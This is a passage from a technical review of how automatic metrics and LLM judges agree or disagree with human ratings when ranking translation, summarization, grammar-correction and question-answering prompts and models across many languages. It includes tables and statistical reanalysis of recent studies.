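The result may also be specific to GPT-5.2. Lai and Li describe an earlier experiment with ChatGPT (He, 2024) in which a basic prompt did better than a translation brief, and a prompt that assigned the role of translator did best.

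The language of the prompt made little difference. Spanish prompts averaged 48.44 on BLEU, English ones 47.98 and Chinese ones 47.61, and their human scores were 8.33, 8.33 and 8.20 respectively. Chinese prompts scored lowest on both, but none of the differences in human scores was significant after correction.

### One step or several

*Translate or Simplify First* (Dahan, Toledano and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways to prompt a model to translate texts between English and French and make them easier to read. A direct prompt asks for both at once. The other four strategies translate first or simplify first, either within one prompt or in two successive prompts.

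Besides BLEU, the study used SARI, a metric for simplification that gives credit for the words a system adds, deletes and keeps. These are the scores of two models on ASSET, a set of English Wikipedia sentences:

| Strategy | GPT-3.5 BLEU | GPT-3.5 SARI | GPT-5.4 Nano BLEU | GPT-5.4 Nano SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 66.09 | 39.18 | 56.43 | 40.55 |
| Simplify, then translate (one prompt) | 59.47 | 41.75 | 54.47 | 42.16 |
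| Translate, then simplify (one prompt) | 57.11 | 42.56 | 51.11 | 41.71 |
| Translate, then simplify (two prompts) | 51.89 | 42.86 | 48.30 | 41.44 |
| Simplify, then translate (two prompts) | 48.03 | 43.68 | 54.18 | 42.38 |

For GPT-3.5, the two orders are exact opposites. For GPT-5.4 Nano, half of the ten pairs are reversed, including all four that involve the direct prompt. The metrics also disagree for other models and on WikiAuto, a larger set of Wikipedia sentences. Across five models and these two sets, the prompt with the best BLEU score was different from the prompt with the best SARI score in all ten cases. The direct prompt had the best BLEU score in eight of them and the worst SARI score in seven.

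In seven of those eight cases, the direct prompt's BLEU score has three asterisks, which usually mark a highly significant difference. No SARI score has them, so the evidence for the SARI half of the reversal is weaker. Some of the SARI gaps are also tiny. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano's five SARI scores on WikiAuto all lie between 33.91 and 34.23.

The choice between these prompts depends mostly on whether the user wants a faithful text or a simple one. Dahan and colleagues conclude that the direct prompt is the most faithful to the original but simplifies least, and that translating first and then simplifying gives the most readable text. Earlier research they cite found that BLEU often falls as texts get simpler, because it penalizes legitimate changes such as splitting a long sentence. The reference texts may exaggerate the direct prompt's lead on BLEU. Google Translate produced them for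 most of the test sets, including ASSET, and a close translation may resemble them more than a free rewrite does.

Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, provide a comparison across many more languages. Four models summarized 200 English news articles in 24 other languages. A model could write the foreign summary in a single step, summarize in English and then translate, or translate the whole article and then summarize. The main metric was G-Eval, a method in which a judge model rates coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The paper also gives ROUGE and BERTScore results for each language, which makes it possible to count how often each strategy came first. For Tiny-Aya-Global, a small model designed for many languages, the counts are:

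| Strategy in first place | Judge average | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Summarize, then translate | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Translate, then summarize | 2 | 13 | 16 |
| Tie for first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The single-step strategy ranked last on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, in 16 of the 18 languages where the judge ranked it first. In Spanish, for example, the judge gave it 4.54 and the summarize-first strategy 4.49, but their ROUGE-1 scores were 0.339 and 0.380.

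Many of the judge's gaps are as small as this one, and the paper reports no significance tests. The judge preferred the single step to summarizing first in 19 of the 24 languages, which would be very unlikely if the gaps were independent noise, but they are not independent. All the languages use the same 200 articles, and the summarize-first strategy starts from an English summary of each article, so a weakness in those summaries would affect every language.

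The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which metric is right. Ryu and colleagues trust the judge more because G-Eval agreed better with people in earlier research, and because ROUGE needs word-splitting tools that many languages lack. Their references are expert English summaries, translated into each language with Google Translate. This might help a strategy that also translates a finished English summary, but it doesn't explain why translating the whole article first most often scored highest on ROUGE-1. The best strategy on ROUGE-1 also varies by model. For the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, summarizing first scored highest on ROUGE-1 in about 20 of the 24 languages, and ROUGE-1 and the judge disagreed on the best strategy in about half of the 24.

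The judge uses only one model and one set of instructions. This is a limitation because *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* found that the same change to the judge prompt can have opposite effects on different judges.

BERTScore is clearly wrong in Khmer, at least. Qwen3.5-2B's single-step Khmer summaries got 1.18 out of 5 from the judge, close to the minimum, but 0.860 on BERTScore, well above the same model's 0.750 for English summaries. Of the three strategies in Khmer, this one ranked first by BERTScore and last by the judge's scores. Ryu and colleagues note that BERTScore supports only some of their languages.

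The best strategy also depends on the language. For the model gpt-oss-20b, the single step and summarizing first were nearly tied in high-resource languages (4.43 and 4.42 on the average of the four ratings). In Burmese, Khmer and Georgian, summarizing first led by 3.47 to 3.23. This is an interaction between strategy and language, but the single step's lead of 0.01 in high-resource languages is too small to call the change a reversal.

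*DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compared two of the same strategies under a single metric, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Summarizing in English before translating raised SEA-LION-v4-27B's score by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and by 1.0 in high-resource ones. *DeepSEA* attributes the gain to the model handling two simple tasks better than one complex one. But an overlap metric might have favored this strategy anyway, as ROUGE-1 did with Tiny-Aya-Global in every language. The larger gain, in low-resource languages, is more believable because the judge in Ryu and colleagues' study also preferred summarizing first in those languages for two of the four models.

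*VoxSumm* (2026) reports better agreement between automatic and human scores. It tested zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on models that summarize spoken news reports in another language. Human ratings of the summaries had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with BERTScore and 0.66 with xCOMET. Even with these correlations, two prompts that perform similarly could easily swap ranks when the metric changes.

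### Agreement in grammar correction

Wisniewski, Solarski and Nowakowski (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM*, found that one prompt performed best in almost every case. They asked 17 models with up to 9 billion parameters to correct sentences in English, German, Italian and Swedish. The first prompt only asked for corrections. The second also told the model to return only the corrected text. The third added to the second by asking for minimal changes and telling the model to leave correct text unchanged.

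Nine metrics in four languages give 36 comparisons of the prompts, each using scores averaged over all the models. The paper reports that the third prompt won 32 of them, but its results table shows 31. In the other five, the second prompt was slightly better on two measures of similarity in English, and the first prompt won in English, German and Italian on a measure of whether the output stays in the original language.

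This is weaker evidence of agreement than the count suggests, because the nine metrics overlap a great deal. Six measure how similar the output is to the uncorrected sentence in meaning, characters, words or length. A seventh is an F1 score for leaving correct sentences unchanged. The third prompt explicitly asks for both.

A program that returned every sentence unchanged would get perfect or nearly perfect scores on the six similarity metrics. It would even beat the third prompt on the F1 score. Of the 2,191 English sentences, 906 were already correct, so copying everything would give

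F1 = 2 × 906 / (2 × 906 + 1,285) = 0.585,

while the models averaged 0.342 with the third prompt. The same calculation favors copying in the other three languages.

The only metric that directly measures correction counts the errors that the program LanguageTool still finds in the output. The third prompt won on this metric too, in all four languages. Its lead over the second prompt was 0.003 in English (0.807 to 0.804) and 0.037 in Italian (0.638 to 0.601). The agreement therefore includes the metric that matters most. However, nobody compared the prompts using human graders or a judge, and the prompt with the best average over 17 models may not be the best for any one of them.

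### Agreement between token F1 and a judge

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* compares metrics that differ more from each other. ("Translation" here means rephrasing, and all the questions are in English.) The models answered using passages from a search system. When a question arrived in pieces, their scores fell almost as much under the judge, GPT-4o-mini, as under token F1. The two losses differed by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.2 to 0.8).

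Across combinations of model, question set and search system, the loss under F1 also correlated at 0.94 with the loss under the judge. With the BM25 search system, the loss was 6.6 points under F1 and 7.7 under the judge, and with LightRAG it was 0.5 under both. The metrics also ranked the search settings almost identically. When the models got the full question, only 1 of the 28 pairs of settings changed order, and the two settings in that pair differed by 0.1 points under F1 and 0.2 under the judge.

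One reason F1 and the judge agreed is that the researchers told every model to put its final answer after the marker "Answer:", and both metrics scored only the text after it. This removes most of the explanation and small talk that would otherwise lower F1. The agreement is reassuring for anyone who extracts short answers before scoring, but it doesn't show that the two metrics would agree on complete, conversational replies.

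*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) shows less agreement in a comparison of five programs that store information for a model to use later. SimpleMem scored well above A-Mem on F1, 0.268 to 0.116, but A-Mem scored higher under all three judge prompts, for example 0.480 to 0.294 under one of them. The top two programs, Nemori and MAGMA, also changed places under two of the three judge prompts. The study compared whole programs rather than prompts for one fixed program, so the cause could be the stored information, the answering prompt or both. The paper emphasizes how similar the judge's rankings were under the three prompts, but this doesn't explain A-Mem's low F1 score.

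### Scoring that exaggerates the effect of a prompt

A harmless change in a prompt's wording can look like a large change in a model's ability if the scoring rule works only for answers in a certain form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models and 12 versions of each prompt, using questions in English. The versions differed in their wording, how they labeled the answer options and how they asked for a reply.

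For each pair of prompt versions, the researchers calculated Spearman's rho between the two rankings of the models, then averaged over all pairs. They did this first with a traditional scoring rule and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging each reply against the correct answer.

| Test | Traditional rule | Rho under the rule | Rho under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Answer likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 |
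| OpenbookQA | Answer likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Token F1 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Matching of mathematical expressions | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows use the same four open models under both kinds of scoring, NarrativeQA uses a different set of four, and MATH uses all seven.

The first three tests are multiple-choice. Under answer-likelihood scoring, the model doesn't write a reply. The program looks up the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 prompts was 0.28 with this method and 0.005 with the judge. A team that used answer likelihood to choose a prompt would therefore see huge differences that almost vanish when the model answers in words. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.17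 for the judge's results, which is impossible for 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

In these three rows, both the answering method and the scoring change, so part of the improvement may come from letting the models write a reply and part from having a judge score it. NarrativeQA is a better test of the metric itself because F1 and the judge both score written answers. The increase there is smaller but still substantial.

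A judge isn't always necessary. The scoring rule for MATH simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts correct answers in different forms. The ranking of the models was as stable under this rule as under the judge. On GPQA Diamond, however, the order of the four models depended heavily on the prompt even under the judge, with a rho of only 0.50.

Hua and colleagues checked the judge against people, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 prompts. People gave the same verdict under every prompt for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Changing the prompt therefore made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, even on MATH, where the ranking of models hardly changed. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, rho for all seven models was 0.96 instead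 of 0.95.

### One metric per task in studies of prompt translation

No published experiment seems to have scored multilingual question-answering prompts with both token F1 and a judge or human graders. The best-known comparisons of translation-based prompting mostly used one metric per task, so they could not have shown a reversal between metrics. Mondshine and colleagues, who tested up to 24 combinations of English and the user's language, used F1 for question answering and for finding names in text, ROUGE for summaries, and accuracy for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Ahuja and colleagues reported both exact match and F1 for question answering, but both metrics depend on the wording of the reference answer.

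This matters most for one of the main findings in *Beyond English*, that question answering usually works best with the context in its original language, especially when the model has seen little text in that language. The reference answers are phrases copied from that context, so a model given the original text can copy the right phrase exactly. With an all-English prompt, software has to translate the answer back, which can lower the F1 score of a correct answer.

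The scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo suggest that this may have happened (the last two columns are calculated from the published percentage leads).

| Language | Best combination | All in the original language | All in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Greek | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Malayalam | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Translating Russian passages into English seems more likely to cause a problem with matching the translated answers than to destroy most of a model's ability to answer questions about the passages, since the same procedure works well for German and Greek. Russian case endings can't be the whole explanation, because Greek has them too. Having a judge read the saved answers could show how much of the difference is real.

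The best combinations' scores are probably also too high. The researchers tested 250 examples per language and took the highest of up to 24 scores. If all 24 combinations were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 4 points too high on average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* also warns against choosing a prompt by its average score alone.

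*How and Where to Translate?* (Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used an even stricter metric. Five models had to identify what a customer writing in Hindi or French wanted by copying the right description from a list. The researchers translated different parts of the prompt from English into the customer's language. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact text of the right description and no other description.

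Translating the list makes the model copy Hindi or French instead of English. A model that picks the right description but changes a character gets no credit, so the scores depend on both understanding and copying. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy in Hindi fell from 45.4% with an English prompt to about 30% when everything was in Hindi, but the metric can't show whether understanding or copying got worse. Gupta and colleagues name trouble with exact copying as one reason for the low scores. Asking for the description's number instead of its text would largely avoid the problem.

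Their results do contain a possible reversal between languages. For BLOOMZ-7b1, translating the whole prompt lowered accuracy in Hindi from 30.8% to 28.6% but raised it in French from 18.6% to 21.1%. With 6,000 messages per language, both gaps are significant even in an unpaired test, and the larger of the two one-sided p-values is about 0.004. But this is the most striking of 25 combinations of model and translation strategy, and correcting for that by multiplying the p-value by 25 gives about 0.11, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

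## Comparisons of models in question answering, summarization and chat

Given the same instructions, one model may answer with a phrase and another with a full sentence. Comparing models therefore also means comparing these habits, which different metrics score differently.

### Short answers in Portuguese

Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, gave four models 50 Portuguese questions about oceanography, the Brazilian coast and climate change. They instructed the models to answer in no more than one short sentence, using only the information supplied. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. GPT-4o rated the answers on the same criteria and was given the question and the source text but not the reference answer.

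| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Completeness (people) | Completeness (judge) | Correctness (people) | Correctness (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.57 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek | 0.46 | 0.80 | 4.37 | 4.04 | 4.71 | 4.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.79 | 4.14 | 3.98 | 4.46 | 4.98 |
| Sabiá-3 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 4.70 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 5.00 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore rank the models in the same order. By our calculation from these scores, that order disagrees with the human ranking on five of the six model pairs for completeness (tau −0.67) and four of the six for correctness (tau −0.33). Sabiá-3, a model developed for Portuguese, ranks last on both automatic metrics and first on all four human criteria.

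The reversal between Sabiá-3 and GPT-4o is almost certainly established, and the average human ratings are enough to test the human side of it. Ratings range from 1 to 5, so an average of 4.70 allows a variance of at most (5 − 4.70) × (4.70 − 1) = 1.11, and an average of 3.95 allows at most 3.10. In the worst case, the differences between the two models' ratings have a standard deviation of 2.81, which gives a standard error of 0.40 for 50 questions. The gap of 0.75 is then 1.9 standard errors from zero, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The true p-value must be much smaller, because the worst case requires every rating to be either 1 or 5. The ROUGE-L gap of 0.11 is also statistically significant unless the differences between the models' scores have a standard deviation above 0.47, which would be remarkably high for a score between 0 and 1.

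Sabiá-3 was not necessarily better at the task as set. Asked how to prevent unwanted flow during offshore drilling, GPT-4o replied only that safety equipment should go inside the blowout preventer. Sabiá-3 gave the same answer but first repeated most of the question. Junqueira and Moreira found that it tended to be wordy despite the instruction to be brief, and that raters rewarded the detail. None of the four human criteria covered brevity, so raters had little reason to penalize wordiness.

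The judge ranked the models in the same order as people did for completeness, but it reversed half the pairs for correctness (tau 0). The correctness result is mostly a ceiling effect. An average of 4.98 over 50 answers means the judge deducted one point in total, and only three points separate first place from last. The judge also gave full marks on every criterion to a clearly wrong answer that human raters scored low. The answer said the text did not specify the location of a particular oil well, but the reference answer named the town.

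GPT-4o judged its own answers along with the others and ranked them last for completeness, so any bias toward its own answers was too weak to raise their rank.

### Greek examinations and a narrow scale

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) tested four models on two sets of Greek exam questions: Prot-Ex, from the entrance exams for selective state schools, and Pan-Ex, from the national university entrance exams. The study scored open-ended answers with BERTScore and with a judge model, Gemma-3-27B, which had grading rules for each subject. It had no human grades to compare these scores against.

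| Model | Prot-Ex, BERTScore | Prot-Ex, judge | Pan-Ex, BERTScore | Pan-Ex, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |

All the BERTScore averages lie between 64 and 71, while the judge's range from 31 to 84. A narrow range doesn't necessarily change the ranking, and on Prot-Ex the two rankings are identical. But on Pan-Ex only three BERTScore points separate first from last, so a bias of a point or two is enough to change the order. Four of the six model pairs on Pan-Ex are reversed (tau −0.33, calculated from the table), and the judge's top model comes last on BERTScore.

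The most important of these reversals concerns KriKri-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on Greek. This training nearly doubled the judge's score on Pan-Ex but slightly lowered the BERTScore.

The multiple-choice questions in Pan-Ex provide an indirect check on the two metrics because they are scored without either one. Gemma answered 72.5% correctly, Qwen 66.1%, KriKri 56.7% and Llama 49.5%. These results support the judge on three of the four reversed pairs, including KriKri and Llama. They support BERTScore on the fourth pair, Gemma and Qwen, which the judge separates by only 1.5 points. However, multiple-choice questions test somewhat different skills, so these results don't establish which model writes better answers.

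Disagreement also varies by subject. Across the ten subjects in Pan-Ex, 21 of 60 pairs are reversed. There are no reversals in physics or modern Greek, but four of the six pairs are reversed in each of Ancient Greek, Latin and biology. Qwen comes last on BERTScore in those three subjects and in economics, and first in four others. The judge ranks it first or second in all four subjects where BERTScore puts it last. The length or format of its answers in those subjects might explain this.

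Kyriazi and colleagues found that the judge occasionally gave a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort. However, BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that the judge marked as zero. The judge comes from the same model family as Gemma-4 but ranked Qwen first overall, so favoritism toward its own family did not decide the top place.

### Local knowledge in text and pictures

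*CUS-QA* gives stronger evidence on this point because people marked the answers as right or wrong. Five models answered text questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, in the local language and in English. Another set of five answered questions about photographs. Two native speakers marked each answer, which counted as correct only if both accepted it. They agreed closely, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84.

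| Metric | Text, ranking models | Text, single answers | Photographs, ranking models | Photographs, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| BLEURT (trained scorer) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | – | −0.27 | – |
| Judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The columns for ranking models give Spearman's rho with the human ranking, averaged over six combinations of country and language. With five models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers rho from 1 to 0.90, so on text questions even the simple metrics usually came within one or two such swaps of the human order. *CUS-QA* attributes this agreement to the many names in the answers, which leave little room for paraphrase.

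In the four comparisons for Czechia and Slovakia, we count 4 pairs of models out of 40 that chrF and people rank in opposite order. All four include Llama 3.1 8B, which chrF ranks higher than people do. For example, people accepted 35.5% of EuroLLM's Czech answers and 28.7% of Llama's, but their chrF scores were 26.2 and 26.5. In each pair, the two models are close in acceptance rate, chrF or both, so none of the reversals is convincing.

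The judge seems to have done even better on text than the published 0.95. The detailed results repeat the Czech automatic scores in the rows for Ukraine, which makes the judge appear to disagree with people about the English questions on Ukraine. A separate table gives different judge scores for Ukraine, and these put the models in the same order as the human scores. With these scores, the judge matches the human ranking of all five text models in all six combinations. The judge was also one of the five models, and both it and people ranked its answers best.

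The human ranking hardly depends on the language and is the same in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, English questions about Ukraine, EuroLLM drops from third to last. It leads Llama 3.1 8B by 4.2 points in Ukrainian and trails it by 3.6 in English. With 385 questions, these gaps are only about 1.4 and 1.1 standard errors if we treat the two models' results as independent, so the change may be noise.

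BERTScore ranks models poorly on questions about photographs. People accepted 14.6% of Llama 4 Scout's Czech answers, the highest share, and 0.9% of Maya's, the lowest, but BERTScore puts Maya slightly ahead, 0.153 to 0.146. It reverses the human ranking for five of the ten pairs of models in this comparison (tau 0).

A likely reason is that nearly all the answers were wrong, so the average depended mostly on how closely the wrong answers resembled the references. Suppose a metric gives correct answers 0.90. Model A is right 15% of the time, and its wrong answers average 0.10. Model B is right 1% of the time, but its wrong answers average 0.25. Model A then scores 0.22 and model B 0.26. Refusals could easily produce such differences, because models often declined to identify public figures in the Czech and Slovak photographs, and a refusal resembles the reference less than a wrong name does.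 The judge avoids this problem as long as it detects the errors, because it gives wrong answers zero.

### Why averages can agree when single answers don't

In every row of the table that has both figures, agreement is higher for ranking models than for judging single answers. The text questions show why, since the judge's errors there largely canceled out. On average, 5% of all answers were wrong ones that the judge accepted, and 4% were correct ones that it rejected. It therefore disagreed with people about 9% of the answers, but it accepted 34% overall, close to the 33% that people accepted.

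A simple model shows when such cancellation works. Suppose that a metric's score for an answer is the human score plus a fixed bias for the model that wrote it plus random noise. If these parts are independent, the correlations with human scores are:

- for single answers: σₕ / √(σₕ² + σ_b² + σₑ²)
- for model averages: σₛ / √(σₛ² + σ_b² + σₑ²/n)

Here σₕ is the standard deviation of the human scores for single answers, and σₛ is the standard deviation of the models' true averages. The metric's biases have standard deviation σ_b, and its noise has standard deviation σₑ. Averaging over n questions divides the noise variance by n but does not change the biases.

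Take a scale from 0 to 100 with σₕ = 30, σₛ = 5 and σₑ = 60. The correlation for single answers is only about 0.45. For model averages, it depends on the number of questions and on the biases:

| Questions | No bias | Biases with a standard deviation of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

With enough questions, even a very noisy metric can rank models almost perfectly, but only if its bias is the same for every model. If its bias varies across models as much as their true quality does, the correlation between metric scores and true quality never rises above 0.71, however large the test set.

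The correlation also depends on the spread in the models' quality. With 500 questions and no bias, reducing σₛ from 5 to 2 lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.60. The text models in *CUS-QA* were easy to rank partly because Llama 3.3 70B led most of the others by a wide margin. The same metric could rank five models of nearly equal quality much less accurately.

In the Portuguese study, the judge's correlation with people on single answers was only 0.38, but the judge ranked the models in the same order as people did. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.01 on single answers and nearly reversed the human ranking. A bias against wordy answers explains this better than random noise, which would have scrambled the ranking rather than systematically favoring the terse models.

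Disagreement among the human graders also limits the correlation for single answers. In the Portuguese study, kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.13 to 0.50. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two graders, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of at most about 0.56 to 0.87 with the average of three graders. The judge's 0.38 is less weak relative to that limit, but grader disagreement can't explain the correlations near zero for ROUGE-L.

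### Eight languages of India

Most of the evidence in *Revisiting Evaluation of Question Answering Systems in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Kumar, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) concerns individual answers. The study compared ten models on questions in Assamese, Dogri, Hindi, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit and Sindhi. Two annotators graded 800 answers from five of the models, 20 per model in each language. They did not read all eight languages and graded English translations of the Assamese, Manipuri and Sindhi answers. ChatGPT also helped with the scoring, so the human scores are not fully independent of language models.

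| Metric | Kendall's tau with human scores, single answers |
|---|---|
| LRM²QAS | 0.40 |
| chrF++ | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 |
| BLEU | 0.23 |
| Judge (DeepSeek 7B) | 0.18 |

LRM²QAS, the study's own metric, translates answers into English and multiplies four scores, for similarity in meaning, coverage of the reference's facts, matching numbers, and support from the context. If there are no ties, its tau of 0.40 means that it puts about 30% of answer pairs in the wrong order, compared with 39% for BLEU. Its lead may be somewhat overstated, because Kumar and colleagues tuned the weights of the four scores on the available datasets. The small DeepSeek model ranked last as a judge, so using a model as a judge is not always better than measuring word overlap.

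BERTScore averages span as narrow a range here as on the Greek exams. All ten models average between about 0.80 and 0.88, while their LRM²QAS averages range from 0.05 to 0.41. GPT-4.1 came first on both LRM²QAS and chrF++, so at least those two metrics would lead to the same choice of model.

The study also reports LRM²QAS scores for eight models in each language, so rankings under one metric can be checked for reversals between languages. Of the 28 pairs of models, 21 have the same order in all eight languages. GPT-4.1 is always first, and Llama-3.1-8B is second in every language except Assamese.

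Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are the most evenly divided pair, with each ahead in four languages. But Qwen's largest lead is only 0.015, in Sindhi. Scores for single answers have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so with 200 questions per language this lead is roughly one standard error or less. The apparent reversals for this pair are therefore weak evidence that the better model depends on the language. Since the metric is applied to English translations, machine translation errors could also produce such small differences.

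### Wordy summaries in German

The largest comparison is *MÖVE*, which ranks 39 models on tasks from the German public sector. Its overall score for summaries is the average of four automatic metrics, including BERTScore, factual correctness and SemScore. For factual correctness, a judge model breaks the summary and the reference into separate claims and calculates an F1 score over the claims. SemScore compares the meaning of the two texts using vectors from a language model.

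Mistral Large 3 ranked first overall, on factual correctness and on SemScore, but 16th on BERTScore. GPT-OSS 120B ranked second on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore. GPT-OSS therefore beats 37 models on factual correctness but only 10 on BERTScore, so the order is reversed in at least 27 of its pairs. Mistral Large 3 adds another 15 reversals. Together, these are at least 42 of the 741 pairs, or about 6%, so tau between the two metrics can't be higher than 0.89 even if all the other pairs agree.

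*MÖVE* attributes the discrepancy to summary length. BERTScore falls as summaries get longer relative to the reference (rho −0.37), while factual correctness is unaffected (rho about 0). The judge condenses a long summary into about as many claims as a short one, which removes the filler before scoring. The discrepancy is confined to six models whose summaries averaged more than three times the length of the reference. The other 33 models rank consistently on both metrics, so the choice of metric matters little unless a model is very wordy.

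The right metric for comparing those six models depends on what the reader needs. Factual correctness measures only whether a summary contains the right claims, so a summary can score well and still be poor, for example because it is too long. An official who wanted a single paragraph might reasonably prefer the BERTScore ranking.

Mistral Large 3 is also the only model in the top statistical tier for summaries, since no other model's 95% confidence interval overlaps its own. But these intervals come from resampling the test documents while keeping the same four metrics and equal weights. They suggest that Mistral would probably win again on similar documents under the same formula, but can't show whether it would win with different metrics or weights.

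In this benchmark, changing the type of document can change the ranking of models more than changing the metric does. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two of the four sets of documents but 27th on Swiss court decisions. The rankings on those decisions and on publications by German ministries had a rho of only 0.46, while the correlation was 0.81 between BERTScore and SemScore and 0.83 between SemScore and factual correctness.

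### Other tasks in the German benchmark

In question answering, the main difference in rankings is between factual correctness and faithfulness, the share of a model's claims that the supplied text supports. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on factual correctness and SemScore but 17th on faithfulness. Across all 39 models, the correlation (rho) between factual correctness and faithfulness was 0.62. Only five of the ten most faithful models were also in the overall top ten.

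A fault in the faithfulness metric may explain part of this. Its judge, GPT-4o Mini, tended to require literal matches and marked down correct paraphrases and logical inferences. The overall ranking is also uncertain, because 15 other models are statistically indistinguishable from the winner. A public office could choose among these 16 models by faithfulness, cost or energy use without a measurable loss in overall score.

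The metrics agree much better on topic extraction, in which a model lists keywords for a document. *MÖVE* uses two scores for this task, one based on similarity in meaning and one on a judge's matching of topics. Their correlation was 0.91, and Gemma2 9B came first on both. Both scores penalize lists that are too long, and overall scores fell sharply as relative length rose (correlation −0.88). The weakest models wrote 20 to 60 times as much as expected. The agreement shows that both metrics detect overlong lists, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on models that all return a list of the right length.

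The benchmark's most open-ended task asked models to speak about values in the German constitution, such as freedom and equality, as if on a political talk show. A judge model and GottBERT, a German language model that the researchers trained on statements by political parties, served as two metrics of how positive each text was toward the value. A high score means the text was one-sided in favor of the value, not that it was better.

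The judge gave Qwen3 30B the third-highest score of the 39 models (0.978), while GottBERT gave it the third-lowest (0.606). The published tables list only the models near the top or bottom of each ranking, and 11 models are listed for both metrics. The metrics rank 28 of the 55 pairs of these models in opposite order, so tau is about zero. Models at the extremes may not be typical of all 39, but the median scores by model size also conflict. Small models had the lowest median under the judge and, for most of the values, the highest under GottBERT. The two metrics therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether larger models defend constitutional values more strongly.

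## The record from machine translation

Machine translation has the longest record of comparisons between automatic metrics and human grades. In WMT, an annual contest that began in 2006, many systems translate the same new texts, and the organizers collect both automatic scores and human grades. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human scores for 16 language pairs, with 18 to 20 machine systems in each.

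Machine translation researchers usually measure agreement between a metric and human judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that both rank in the same order. If there are no ties, the remaining pairs are reversed, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.60.

### How large a gap has to be

Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the gap. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, measured this with 6,530 pairs of systems from a private Microsoft collection. They sorted the pairs by the size of the metric's gap, calculated the accuracy among the 300 pairs closest to each size, and fitted a smooth curve. The table shows how many points of difference each metric needs. (CometKiwi is a trained scorer that works without a reference.)

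| Accuracy | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The curve has the form a / (1 + e^(−bx)), where x is the gap. BLEU's published thresholds fit a = 0.88 and b = 1.0, so its accuracy levels off at about 88% however large the gap. The curve gives 44% for a gap of zero, where accuracy should be 50%, so the thresholds for very small gaps are approximate.

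A significance test doesn't replace these thresholds, because a larger test set makes the same gap more statistically significant without making people much more likely to notice it.

The thresholds also average over two very different kinds of comparison. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched the human order about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. CometKiwi was much less affected by this difference. The paper concludes that BLEU and chrF should never be used to compare unrelated systems.

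### The 2025 rankings before and after human grading

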